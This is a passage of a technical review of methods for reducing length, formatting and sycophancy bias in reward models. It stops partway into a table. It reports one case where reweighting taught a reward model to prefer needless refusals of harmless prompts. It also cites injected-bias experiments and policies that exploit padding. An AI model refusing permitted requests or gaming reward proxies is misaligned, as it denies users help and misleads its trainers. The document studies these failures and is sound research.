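Balancing treats every pair with the same length difference alike, but some pairs may teach the cue more than others. Singhal and colleagues looked for such pairs by training reward models for five epochs and recording the score gap on each training pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, which suggests the models learned little from those pairs. When the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, including in most of the cases where the model strongly favoured the wrong answer. The researchers suspect that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs has a disproportionate effect, which would not show up in a count of how often the longer answer wins.

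*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets each pair's weight by testing the reward model while it trains. Before training, it uses fixed rules to write altered versions of each chosen answer. The rules remove Markdown, cut repetition, replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones, and shorten the answer if it is much longer than the rejected one. Maths and code have their own, more cautious rules. An altered version must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original (85% in maths, 75% in code), and in maths and code it must also keep every number.

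These altered answers are probes, and the reward model never trains on them directly. Let m be the current score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and let m′ be the gap after an altered version replaces the chosen answer. The sensitivity of the pair is

s = average of |m − m′| + μ × share of altered versions with m′ < 0,

where μ sets the size of an extra penalty for versions that lose to the rejected answer. The pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry loss is then

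w = max( 0.1, 1 − s ).

Suppose a pair has a score gap of 1.0. If its two altered versions have gaps of 0.8 and 0.6, the average shift is 0.3 and the weight is 0.7. If the gaps are 0.2 and −0.2, the average shift is 1.0 and the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. A pair with no valid altered version keeps its full weight.

Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. Compared with ordinary training, their method raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4B model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8B model. Accuracy on the Easy split changed by no more than 0.2 points. On the Normal split, where both answers have the same style, accuracy rose by 3.8 points for the 4B model and 1.4 for the 8B model, so the models seem to have become somewhat better at judging content as well. On RewardBench 2, the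 4B model gained 2.6 points, but the 8B model gained only 0.1. Liu and colleagues don't report variation between training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

The timing of the weights mattered a great deal:

| When the 4B model's weights were computed | Hard accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% | 66.4% |
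| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Repeatedly, at the lowest frequency tested | 44.1% | 70.6% |
| Throughout training, after the warm-up | 50.0% | 73.1% |

Weights computed before training did worse than no weights. The model has not yet learned to score answers at that stage, so its reactions to the altered versions are a poor predictor of which cues it will come to use. The warm-up seems less important, since overall accuracy was still 72.0% when it was skipped but the weights were kept up to date. Most of the harm apparently comes from continuing to use weights that no longer match the model.

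The method has some weaknesses. It measures score shifts on the reward model's own scale, so if the scores spread out during training, more pairs will reach the floor even if the model's relative dependence on style hasn't changed. It alters only the chosen answers, so it can miss cues in the rejected ones. The penalty also applies whenever m′ is below zero, even if the model had already ranked the original pair wrongly. In some of those pairs, the model will have scored a long, bad answer above a short, good one, and these are the pairs that could correct a bias towards length.

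Shortening an answer can also remove useful information, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may sometimes do this. A 55% overlap in tokens is low enough to allow it. When it happens, the reward model is right to change its score.

### Working backwards from a target

Wang and colleagues use patterning, a method that starts from a desired change in a trained reward model's behaviour and calculates which training pairs need more weight to produce it. They applied it to the Gemma 2 9B reward model described earlier.

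They first estimate how each training pair affects the model's loss on each RM-Bench split. Retraining once for every pair would be far too expensive. Instead, they add noise to the trained model's parameters and sample many slightly different versions that still fit the training data well. If the versions that do better on a particular training pair also tend to do better on Hard, then giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on Hard. They call the size of this effect the pair's susceptibility:

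susceptibility = −Cov( loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss ),

where Cov is the covariance across the sampled versions. As a small example, take two versions. In one, the pair's loss is 0.1 above the training average and the Hard loss is 1.05. In the other, the pair's loss is 0.1 below the average and the Hard loss is 0.95. The covariance is 0.005 and the susceptibility is −0.005, so more weight on this pair should reduce the Hard loss.

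Doing this for three splits and 74,508 training pairs gives a table with three rows and 74,508 columns, written χ. They then choose a target, a list of the changes they want in the three losses. Their main target is (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. Countless sets of weights would satisfy three conditions. They use the pseudo-inverse of the table, χ⁺, which picks the set with the smallest total squared change:

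weight of pair j = 1 + α × ( χ⁺ × target )ⱼ.

The strength α is 250 for this target. Finally, they train a new reward model from the start on the weighted data.

When a pair's weight is negative, Wang and colleagues swap the chosen and rejected answers and use the weight's absolute value. This affects 5.3% of pairs under the main target, so the method reverses some recorded preferences as well as reweighting them. The theory behind the formula holds only for small changes, and these are not small. Wang and colleagues say that the formula gives a direction for the changes, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding.

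Over five training runs, Hard accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points (standard error 1.2), Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and Normal accuracy fell by 1.5. The reward model therefore relied much less on style, but it didn't get better at recognising a correct answer when both answers had the same style.

The results differed widely between kinds of prompt, which the average does not show. In chat, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, leaving the two almost equal. In code, Hard accuracy barely changed, from 29.1% to 29.4%, and remained far below chance.

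### Tracing a failure to particular pairs

The most serious side effect was a drop in accuracy on harmless prompts that look alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. Each prompt is paired with an answer and a refusal, and the reward model should score the answer higher. On the Easy versions of these pairs, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Because every weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the training data. They found 2,112 pairs in which people had rejected a refusal in favor of an answer more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset. Of these, 27.3% had their labels reversed, so the new model was being taught to prefer needless refusals in several hundred cases. Nearly all of these pairs came from harmless prompts in WildGuard, a safety dataset.

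A full answer is usually longer than a refusal, so a method that teaches the model to disfavor longer responses will also push it towards refusals. Judging by other pairs with a similar gap in length, length accounts for about 60% of the reduction in the weights of these answer-refusal pairs.

They tested this explanation by resetting the 2,112 weights to 1 and retraining. Accuracy then fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the overall gain on Hard rose slightly, to 14.6. This is good evidence that these pairs caused most of the damage, although about a third of it remains unexplained.

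A more detailed target with separate goals for five kinds of prompt avoided most of the problem without a manual fix, and accuracy on the Easy versions of the harmless prompts fell by only 1.7 points. Overall, accuracy rose by 10.2 points on Hard versions and fell by 5.6 on Easy ones. But this target reversed the labels of 18.1% of pairs, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

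Wang and colleagues also tested whether they needed susceptibilities by setting the weights from length difference alone, leaving pairs with extreme differences unchanged. In a single run, Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, so the model now favoured plainer answers. RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points. Strong length weights can therefore overcorrect badly, as in the invented 60:40 example. But Wang and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the length weights, and they accept that a milder version might do better.

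Patterning's own weights correlated only weakly with length (−0.23). Their relation to lists and headings almost disappeared among pairs of similar length. The main target therefore seems to have acted mostly on length and on other properties that the paper's list of surface features doesn't capture.

The weights also worked on other models from the same family. Wang and colleagues reused them to train reward models from Gemma 2 2B and 27B, and Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 and 13.6 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Reusing the weights within a family avoids estimating the susceptibilities again, which took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs.

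These results also qualify the lesson from DynaCF. Patterning's weights work even though it computes them only once, perhaps because they come from a model that has finished training and acquired the bias. Fixed weights may be harmful mainly when they come from a model that has barely begun training.

### A target set and scored on RM-Bench

Patterning uses the losses on RM-Bench's splits to define its target and the accuracies on the same splits to measure success. This is a weaker test than evaluating on unseen data, because some of the gain could come from properties specific to RM-Bench, such as the way GPT-4o shortens an answer.

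The method is less likely to overfit RM-Bench than one that trains on the benchmark directly, because it never trains on RM-Bench answers and its main target has only three numbers. Still, each susceptibility depends on RM-Bench's comparisons, and Wang and colleagues chose the target and α after trying several settings on the benchmark. The transfer to other Gemma models doesn't rule out overfitting, because they measured it on RM-Bench too.

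Another method, SteerRM, gives a rough idea of how much familiarity with the benchmark can raise a score. It suppresses internal features associated with Markdown while a trained reward model is running. Wang and colleagues report that it raised the Hard accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B by 9.2 points when its developers identified the features from separately written pairs, and by 13.2 points when they used pairs from RM-Bench. If patterning benefits from familiarity to a similar degree, most of its improvement would carry over to new data, but SteerRM works so differently that this is only a guess.

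The patterned models did worse on RewardBench 2, the main independent check. Part of that loss may be harmless, because a model that stops rewarding length will lose accuracy wherever the better answers happen to be longer. Wang and colleagues also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so it isn't fully held out. A gentler target, (4, −1, −2) with α = 100, raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points with no measurable change on RewardBench 2.

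I would be more convinced by a result on prompts that played no part in setting the target.

The simplest test would be to set the target on half of RM-Bench's prompts and measure accuracy on the other half. A stronger test would use the verbose and concise maths solutions that Fein and colleagues built. DynaCF avoids this circularity because its weights come from altered training answers, although Liu and colleagues compared its settings on the same benchmarks they report.

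### Curating far more data

Many developers spend more to collect a much larger set of comparisons, then filter it. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are the leading example. Wang and colleagues write that the models' developers combined human and machine work to select 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. That is about 350 times as many pairs as patterning used.

The table sets the three approaches side by side.

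| Starting model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
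| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning, main target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning, detailed target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 29.4 |

Patterning with the main target leaves the smallest gap, but largely because it lowers Easy accuracy. The curated models have much higher Normal accuracy, so they are better at telling right answers from wrong ones when style doesn't help. A model that can do this has less need to use length as a proxy. Reweighting can only change how much each existing pair counts, so it is unlikely to match that improvement when those pairs contain little information about correctness.

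The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curation, because the Skywork models also had far more data. The starting model also matters. Skywork-Reward-V2 trained from Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.5% on Hard, 16.4 points above the version trained from Qwen3-8B. Another Llama version, trained with the 40-million-pair set, reached 93.5%, so the number of pairs may matter as much as how carefully the developers filtered them.

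High scores on all three splits don't guarantee that a reward model treats length correctly, either. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised verbose maths solutions. RM-Bench's Easy split doesn't expose this penalty, probably because its longer answers add detail as well as words.

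## Training on pairs that vary one named cue

Counterfactual data augmentation adds newly written pairs for comparisons that nobody collected, such as the same answer with and without a list. Reweighting can't supply these missing comparisons.

The method comes from text classification. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference With Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2020) used it to weaken classifiers' reliance on spurious correlations. In a film review, for instance, an editor might replace "gripping" with "dull" and change the label from positive to negative. Because the other words stay the same, only the edited word can explain the new label. With reward models, the developer usually changes a feature that shouldn't matter instead of one that should, then picks a label that gives the model no credit for relying on it.

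### Making a pair

The developer names a cue, takes an existing answer and has a language model rewrite it so that only the cue changes. The next step is to check that the rewrite is as good as the original, by hand or with another model, and to drop the failures. Each surviving pair gets a label and joins the ordinary preference pairs, or the developer uses it to fine-tune a finished reward model. (DynaCF makes similar rewrites but uses them only to set weights.)

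Suppose someone asks what they need to renew a library card, and the original answer is "Bring a photo ID and proof of address." These invented rewrites each change one cue:

| Cue | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|
| Length | To renew your card, there are two things that you will need to have with you. The first is a photo ID, and the second, which you should also bring, is proof of address. |
| Formatting | Bring: • **a photo ID** • **proof of address** |
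| Tone | Great question! Absolutely, just bring a photo ID and proof of address! |

All of them contain the same information as the original, but they may not be equally good. The padded version takes longer to read, and some people would find the list easier to use.

### A tie or a penalty

Write d for the score of the version with the cue minus the score of the version without it, and t for the probability with which the version with the cue should win. The Bradley-Terry loss extends to any such target:

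loss = −t ln σ(d) − (1 − t) ln σ(−d).

Let d be the score of the version with the cue minus the score of the version without it, and let t be the target probability that the version with the cue is preferred. The slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − t. A tie label sets t = 0.5, so the slope is zero when the two versions score the same, and the pair stops changing the model. Labelling the version with the cue as worse sets t = 0, which penalizes the cue. The slope is then 0.5 when the scores are equal and still 0.12 at d = −2, so training keeps lowering the score of the version with the cue relative to the other version even after it has fallen below it.

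The invented dataset from earlier, in which the longer of two equally good answers won 60 of 100 pairs, shows how much this matters. If length is the only feature that separates the answers, the best prediction is the average of all the targets, so the score gap in favour of the longer answer depends on the added pairs as follows:

| Pairs added | Score gap with tie labels | Score gap with penalty labels |
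|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.20 | −0.85 |
| 400 | 0.08 | −1.99 |

Ties shrink the preference for length but can't reverse it. Adding exactly 20 penalty pairs removes it, and adding more creates the opposite bias. With 100 added pairs and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply its odds of writing the long answer by about 7 under ties and divide them by about 4,800 under penalties. A developer who uses penalties therefore has to match the number of pairs to the strength of the original bias.

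If length was a proxy for quality that the reward model can't measure any other way, ties weaken that useful signal along with the bias.

Real comparisons also contain ties, but many datasets record a winner for every pair. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data underestimates how strong people's preferences are. Giving ties a target of 0.5 doesn't fix this, because on average it affects the loss the same way as choosing the winner by coin flip. The underestimate is zero when two answers are equal in quality, so it matters here only if the rewrite changed the answer's quality.

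### Asking people whether the versions are equal

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues collected human judgements on rewritten pairs for five cues: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They call an answer vague if it makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

They wrote or collected 100 questions for each cue, and GPT-4o produced the answers. To make the pairs they used RATE's double rewriting. Three people judged each pair. For vagueness, where the questions were about language-processing research, the judges were three of the authors. They then compared the judgements with the choices of four open reward models, all trained on the same Skywork data, and of three commercial models acting as judges. They define two measures for each cue:

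- skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the cue
- miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

A reward model can match the human skew and still have high miscalibration. If people and the model each prefer the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs, their skews match, but if the two sets of 50 don't overlap, miscalibration is 100%. The sycophancy results were similar, with the reward models' skew close to the human rate but miscalibration at 40.6%.

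Overall, the models preferred the version with the cue in more than 60% of cases, and average miscalibration was 39.4%. The preference rate has to be compared with the human rate to show bias. Reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, the highest rate for any cue, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the rates were 47.5% and 20.9%, so a preference rate below 50% can still reflect a strong bias.

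These human rates suggest that neither a tie nor a full penalty is the right label for most of the cues. People preferred the padded answers in about a third of pairs, so a tie would overrate those answers and a full penalty would underrate them. A developer could set the target t to the measured rate, about 0.34 for length and 0.21 for jargon. For structure, the same rule would give a target near 0.9 and leave the models' preference almost unchanged. These targets reflect what people choose, which isn't always what helps them, and majority votes exaggerate individual raters' preferences.

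Human votes are a weak standard for some cues. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it can't fall below 67%. The score for length was 71.9%, so only about one pair in six had a unanimous vote. Three people choosing between two answers by coin flip would be unanimous one time in four, though raters could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. A reward model can't match such divided votes closely, however well it treats length.

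They also looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the cues correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models had apparently developed a much stronger preference from a mild imbalance in their training data, although this comparison alone can't show that the data caused it.

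### A thousand penalties

For the repair, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed the cue and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. The label is fairly safe because adding jargon, for example, is unlikely to make a rejected answer the better one. But training on these pairs still penalizes the cue. If the chosen answer leads by one point on quality and the cue adds nothing to the score, the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap still has a magnitude of 0.27, so training can reduce the loss further by giving the cue a negative score.

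They fine-tuned the finished reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per cue, adding 250 ordinary examples for structure and jargon. The models had originally trained on about 80,000 pairs. The changes, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Cue | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
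| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Vagueness and jargon account for nearly all the improvement in miscalibration, and they are the only cues for which the interval excludes zero.

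Results for structure and sycophancy got slightly worse, though by less than the margin of error. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection. The reward models already matched people on structure and chose flattering responses less often than people did, so a penalty could only move them away from the human rate. Measuring the human rate first would have shown that these two cues needed no penalty.

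The success with vagueness is also easier to explain than the others. GPT-4o rewrote answers under instructions to mention more aspects of the topic without giving enough detail about them, so the vague answers were actually worse. Training on them taught the reward models something about quality, so labeling the pairs as ties would have been a mistake.

One reward model can learn several corrections at once. Fine-tuning on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness cut the length skew from 60.1% to 45.2%, the jargon skew from 47.5% to about 23%, and the vagueness skew from about 61% to 38.5%. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy against any of these reward models.

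### Holding length fixed, then holding content fixed

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, extended this approach to training a policy. They focus on length and use two kinds of rewrite. The first changes an answer's length while keeping its content, by adding or removing filler, repetition and redundant phrases. The second changes the content while keeping the length, by removing details, substituting facts or making figures of speech literal.

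They sort answers into five length bands, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens, and treat answers in the same band as equally long. From a public collection of 699,000 preference pairs, they sampled 50,000 in which the preferred answer was in a higher band than the other. GPT-4o-mini then wrote about 945,000 variants, split almost evenly between the two kinds.

Kim and colleagues next looked for pairs in which length determined a reference reward model's preference. If the model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, for example, they replaced A with a version cut to B's length, and also tried lengthened versions of B. They classified the pair as length-biased if the model's preference reversed in more than half of these comparisons, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%).

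Each length-biased pair then supplies two sorts of training example:

- B is chosen over A′, which has A's content at B's length.
- A is chosen over A″, which has A's length but altered content.

The final set had 412,286 examples. Kim and colleagues excluded ties from both diagnosis and training, so the reward model never trains on A and A′ as equals. Their loss is max(0, 0.5 − score of chosen + score of rejected), which is zero once the chosen answer scores at least 0.5 higher than the rejected one.

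The labels in the first group are the weakest part of the design. They come from changes in the reference model's rankings, and Kim and colleagues discarded the original preference labels. If cutting A to B's length removed something useful, B is better than A′, but that doesn't show that A won because it was long. The reference model was OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open language model, and they describe no preference training for it before this step. Without such training, its scores would be a poor measure of quality.

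### Reward models near chance, policies that win more

Kim and colleagues compared a baseline reward model, HRO, with two corrected ones. They trained the first corrected model from OpenLLaMA-3B using only the new pairs, and made the second by training HRO further on the same pairs. They tested the models on RewardBench and on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. From the Chatbot Arena data, they kept only the comparisons in which the winning answer was at least two length bands shorter than the losing one.

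| Reward model | RewardBench average | RewardBench chat | Arena pairs with a shorter winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRO (baseline) | 48.6% | 71.8% | 24.9% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B trained on the new pairs | 48.6% | 46.6% | 50.8% |
| HRO trained further on the new pairs | 50.6% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The baseline's 24.9% accuracy on the Arena pairs is strong evidence of length bias, which the corrected models no longer have. But the corrected models score roughly 50% in every column, which is what guessing would give. Kim and colleagues describe these models as more balanced across RewardBench's categories, which is because their accuracy is close to chance in all of them, including chat, where the baseline had been well above chance.

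On the harder RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, the paper reports averages of 25.0% for the baseline and about 28% for the two corrected models. But the baseline's five category scores average 29.3%, so by the paper's definition of the average, the baseline did slightly better than both corrected models.

The policy results look much better. Kim and colleagues trained policies with PPO, starting from a fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, and evaluated them on AlpacaEval with Llama-2-7B-chat as the reference model.

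| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| PPO with HRO | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| PPO with the corrected models | 36.1% and 37.2% | 30.7% and 32.6% | 1,072 and 1,118 |

(The paper's main text and appendix disagree about which corrected policy is which, but the two are so close that it hardly matters.)

The answers became about half as long without losing more often. The plain win rate rose by only 2 to 4 points, which is less than the starting policy's variation over three runs (21.7% to 31.6%). Most of the improvement appears after the adjustment for length, which gives shorter answers more credit. With two newer Llama models as the reference, the length-controlled rate rose from 2.0% to about 6.2% and from 7.1% to about 12.5%, while the plain rate rose by only about one point each time.

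Reward models with near-chance accuracy seem unlikely to have improved the content of a policy's answers. They may mainly have made the answers less rambling, which could well help a 3-billion-parameter model. A control policy trained only to hit a target length, like the one Singhal and colleagues used, would show how much of the gain comes from shorter answers alone.

### Making length depend on the request

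A reward model should take length into account when a user asks for a hundred words. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* argues that earlier corrections for length bias made reward models less accurate because they did not account for how the preferred length varies between queries.

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train the reward model to compare an answer's length with the length requested in the prompt. The figures below come from the 2025 version of the paper, which the ICLR conference published in 2026.

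They first tested how much ordinary reward models use the prompt. They trained six models on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human preferences, and then replaced every test prompt with the words "empty prompt". Accuracy hardly changed, from 56–64% to 58–65%, and the models made the same choice as before in at least 88% of pairs. The models rewarded length, but when one answer met a requested length and the other didn't, they picked the right one only about half the time.

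Adding a length limit to the prompt of an ordinary preference pair, then choosing the answer that obeys it, taught the models to follow limits but made them worse at judging content. Cai and colleagues therefore keep the answer fixed and vary the prompt, in an approach they call the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the prompt is "Explain how vaccines work", the chosen answer has 180 words and the rejected one has 90. Adding "in 100 words or less" produces two new comparisons:

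- The chosen answer breaks the limit, so it should score higher with the original prompt than with the limited one.
- The rejected answer meets the limit, so it should score higher with the limited prompt than with the original.

The loss for the new data is the sum of two Bradley-Terry terms:

loss = −ln σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x + limit it breaks, chosen) ) − λ ln σ( r(x + limit it meets, rejected) − r(x, rejected) ),

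where λ sets the weight of the second term. Training uses these pairs together with the original ones, which roughly doubles the amount of data.

Both comparisons are necessary because a model could satisfy the first alone by lowering the score whenever a prompt contains a limit, or the second alone by raising it. With both in the data, it has to check the answer's length against the limit. When Cai and colleagues removed either type of comparison, accuracy on length instructions was between 33% and 46%, and accuracy on content fell to between 50% and 59%.

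This design avoids the hardest part of the method, rewriting answers. A word count shows whether an answer meets a length limit, so the labels are reliable and building the pairs requires no external language model.

However, the new pairs don't directly penalize length bias. If the reward model adds a fixed bonus for every extra word, that bonus is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels out. Cai and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained to detect length explicitly will rely on it less when the prompt doesn't mention it. The loss doesn't guarantee this, so the hypothesis depends on experimental evidence.

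To test it, they had GPT-4o rewrite each evaluation pair twice, once with the better answer shorter and once with it longer, so that a model using only length would score 50%. Ordinary reward models scored between 54.3% and 60.8%, and the new ones between 69.6% and 73.1%. All six models, which ranged from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, improved.

The new method also improved policies. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and had a language model compare its answers with the starting model's. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, the new method raised the win rate from 38.3% to 44.1% and cut the average answer length from 671 to 308. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the win rate rose from 40.3% to 49.3% and the length fell from 597 to 277. Both win rates are still below half, so they don't show a clear improvement on the starting model, though training may not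 have harmed the policy if some comparisons ended in ties.

The same loss also works inside DPO. Across four starting models, the win rate rose by 11.8 to 21.8 points over ordinary DPO, and the answers got shorter every time. Such judges usually prefer long answers, so the gains are fairly convincing. However, all the new length limits in training are explicit, so these results don't show whether a reward model trained this way also recognises that a question about drug interactions needs a longer answer than one about a capital city.

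### Errors in the rewrites

In the other two methods, the accuracy of the labels depends on the quality of the rewrites. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length cue with a sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds that the exercise should be aerobic and last at least 30 minutes a day, which is useful information. A reward model that learns to penalise such answers may also penalise useful detail elsewhere.

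Kim and colleagues have the reverse problem, because some of their altered answers aren't worse. One original answer praises a singer's albums in general terms. The rewrite meant to be worse names two of his hit songs and the albums they came from, and training would treat this more specific answer as the worse one. In another example, "Studying improves cognitive skills" becomes "Reading books enhances memory and focus", which is different but hardly worse.

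They checked the rewrites with a classifier that predicts whether two answers have the same content. But they trained it on the rewrites, using labels that recorded which kind of edit GPT-4o-mini had been told to make. The classifier could learn to predict which edit was requested even when GPT-4o-mini had failed to make it. It removed about 1% of the variants or fewer, so either there were very few errors or it missed most of them. Human checks on a few hundred pairs would be more informative.

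Edited pairs may also fit the Bradley-Terry model badly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) finds that whether the model can represent a dataset depends on a form of independence between the chosen and rejected answers. Writing one answer by editing the other strongly violates this independence. The paper treats the violation as a warning sign about the data, but doesn't show that reward models trained on edited pairs perform worse.

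### How many pairs, and which cues

The best number of synthetic pairs is unknown. Every pair in Kim and colleagues' training set contains a rewritten answer, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues added at most 1,500 pairs to models that had seen 80,000. Neither group compared different amounts. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with injected biases suggests that under 1% of the data can be enough to shift a reward model when nothing else in the data contradicts it. Correcting a bias is probably harder, since the original pairs still reinforce it if the developer mixes them in. Fine-tuning on the synthetic pairs afterwards avoids this conflict, but with penalty labels it also removes the main safeguard against overcorrection.

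I would expect the effect of a given number of pairs to depend heavily on how varied they are.

Joshi and He (2022) raised this problem for text classifiers in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. As Bharadwaj and colleagues summarise it, counterfactual examples that don't target a specific feature can fail because they lack diversity. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore target specific cues, which makes each example more relevant, but a model trained on narrow edits can still learn something too narrow. For example, a reward model could learn to penalise the phrases GPT-4o typically uses as padding while still favouring length in other forms. The tests in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-4o made the test pairs with the same rewriting prompts as the training pairs. Padding written by people or by a different model would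 be a better test.

The recipe also doesn't correct cues nobody has named. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures reliance on paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt, none of which is among the five cues Bharadwaj and colleagues correct. An edit meant to change one cue can also introduce another. Some of Kim and colleagues' length edits turn prose into bullet points or make the tone more conversational, so a label meant to correct length also affects how the reward model scores lists and informality.

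## Building pairs without naming the cue in advance

In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues try to cover all cues at once, named or not, by keeping the answers the same and changing the prompt. An answer about vaccines keeps its length, bullet points and tone when it is paired with a question about bicycle repair, but it is no longer a good answer. A reward model that based its scores only on form would give it the same score for both questions.

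### Borrowing answers from other prompts

The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two answers determine a signal S, which measures how much better one answer serves the prompt than the other. The two answers alone determine an artefact A, which covers length, formatting, stock phrases and anything else a reader could see without the prompt. An arrow runs from S to the preference label, and the open question is whether one also runs from A to the label.

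Ordinary preference data can't always settle this, as the first section mentioned. The proof is short. Write the label as

P(first answer preferred) = σ( b₁S + b₂A ),

and suppose that S and A are equal in every pair. A model with b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 0 ignores the artefact, and a model with b₁ = b₂ = 1 uses it, but both compute 2S and make identical predictions. Real correlations are weaker, and any pair in which signal and artefact disagree helps to tell the two models apart. The new data should supply many such pairs.

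To build them, Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, so that each row holds its own prompt and two answers, plus the answers from two other rows. They then compare the six answers under the row's own prompt and label each comparison by rule:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, it wins, even if people rejected it in the original pair.
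- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

Six answers make 15 pairs. One is the original pair, eight compare one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed one, and six are ties between two borrowed answers, so each original pair yields 14 new ones.

In the eight mixed comparisons, every answer wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times when used as a response to other rows' prompts. Any feature visible without the prompt therefore appears in winning answers exactly as often as in losing ones, so nobody has to identify the feature in advance.

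Most of the new pairs would add little to a reward model's training, because off-topic answers are easy to spot. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model on the 700,000 original pairs and ran it on a random half of the new ones. They kept a new pair only if the predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the target, which for a tie means below 0.3 or above 0.7. The final set had 2.4 million examples, including the originals, which implies that the ordinary model was off by at least 0.2 on roughly a third of the new pairs it scored.

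The filter breaks the symmetry, probably in a helpful direction. A reward model that favours length makes its worst mistakes when a long borrowed answer is paired with a short relevant one, so the filter tends to keep those pairs. The chosen answer was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the final dataset chosen answers were shorter on average than rejected ones.

### Shorter answers that win more often

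Both reward models started from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model from Google. They read the two answers together and output the probability that the first is better, instead of scoring each answer separately. Their accuracies on RewardBench were:

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
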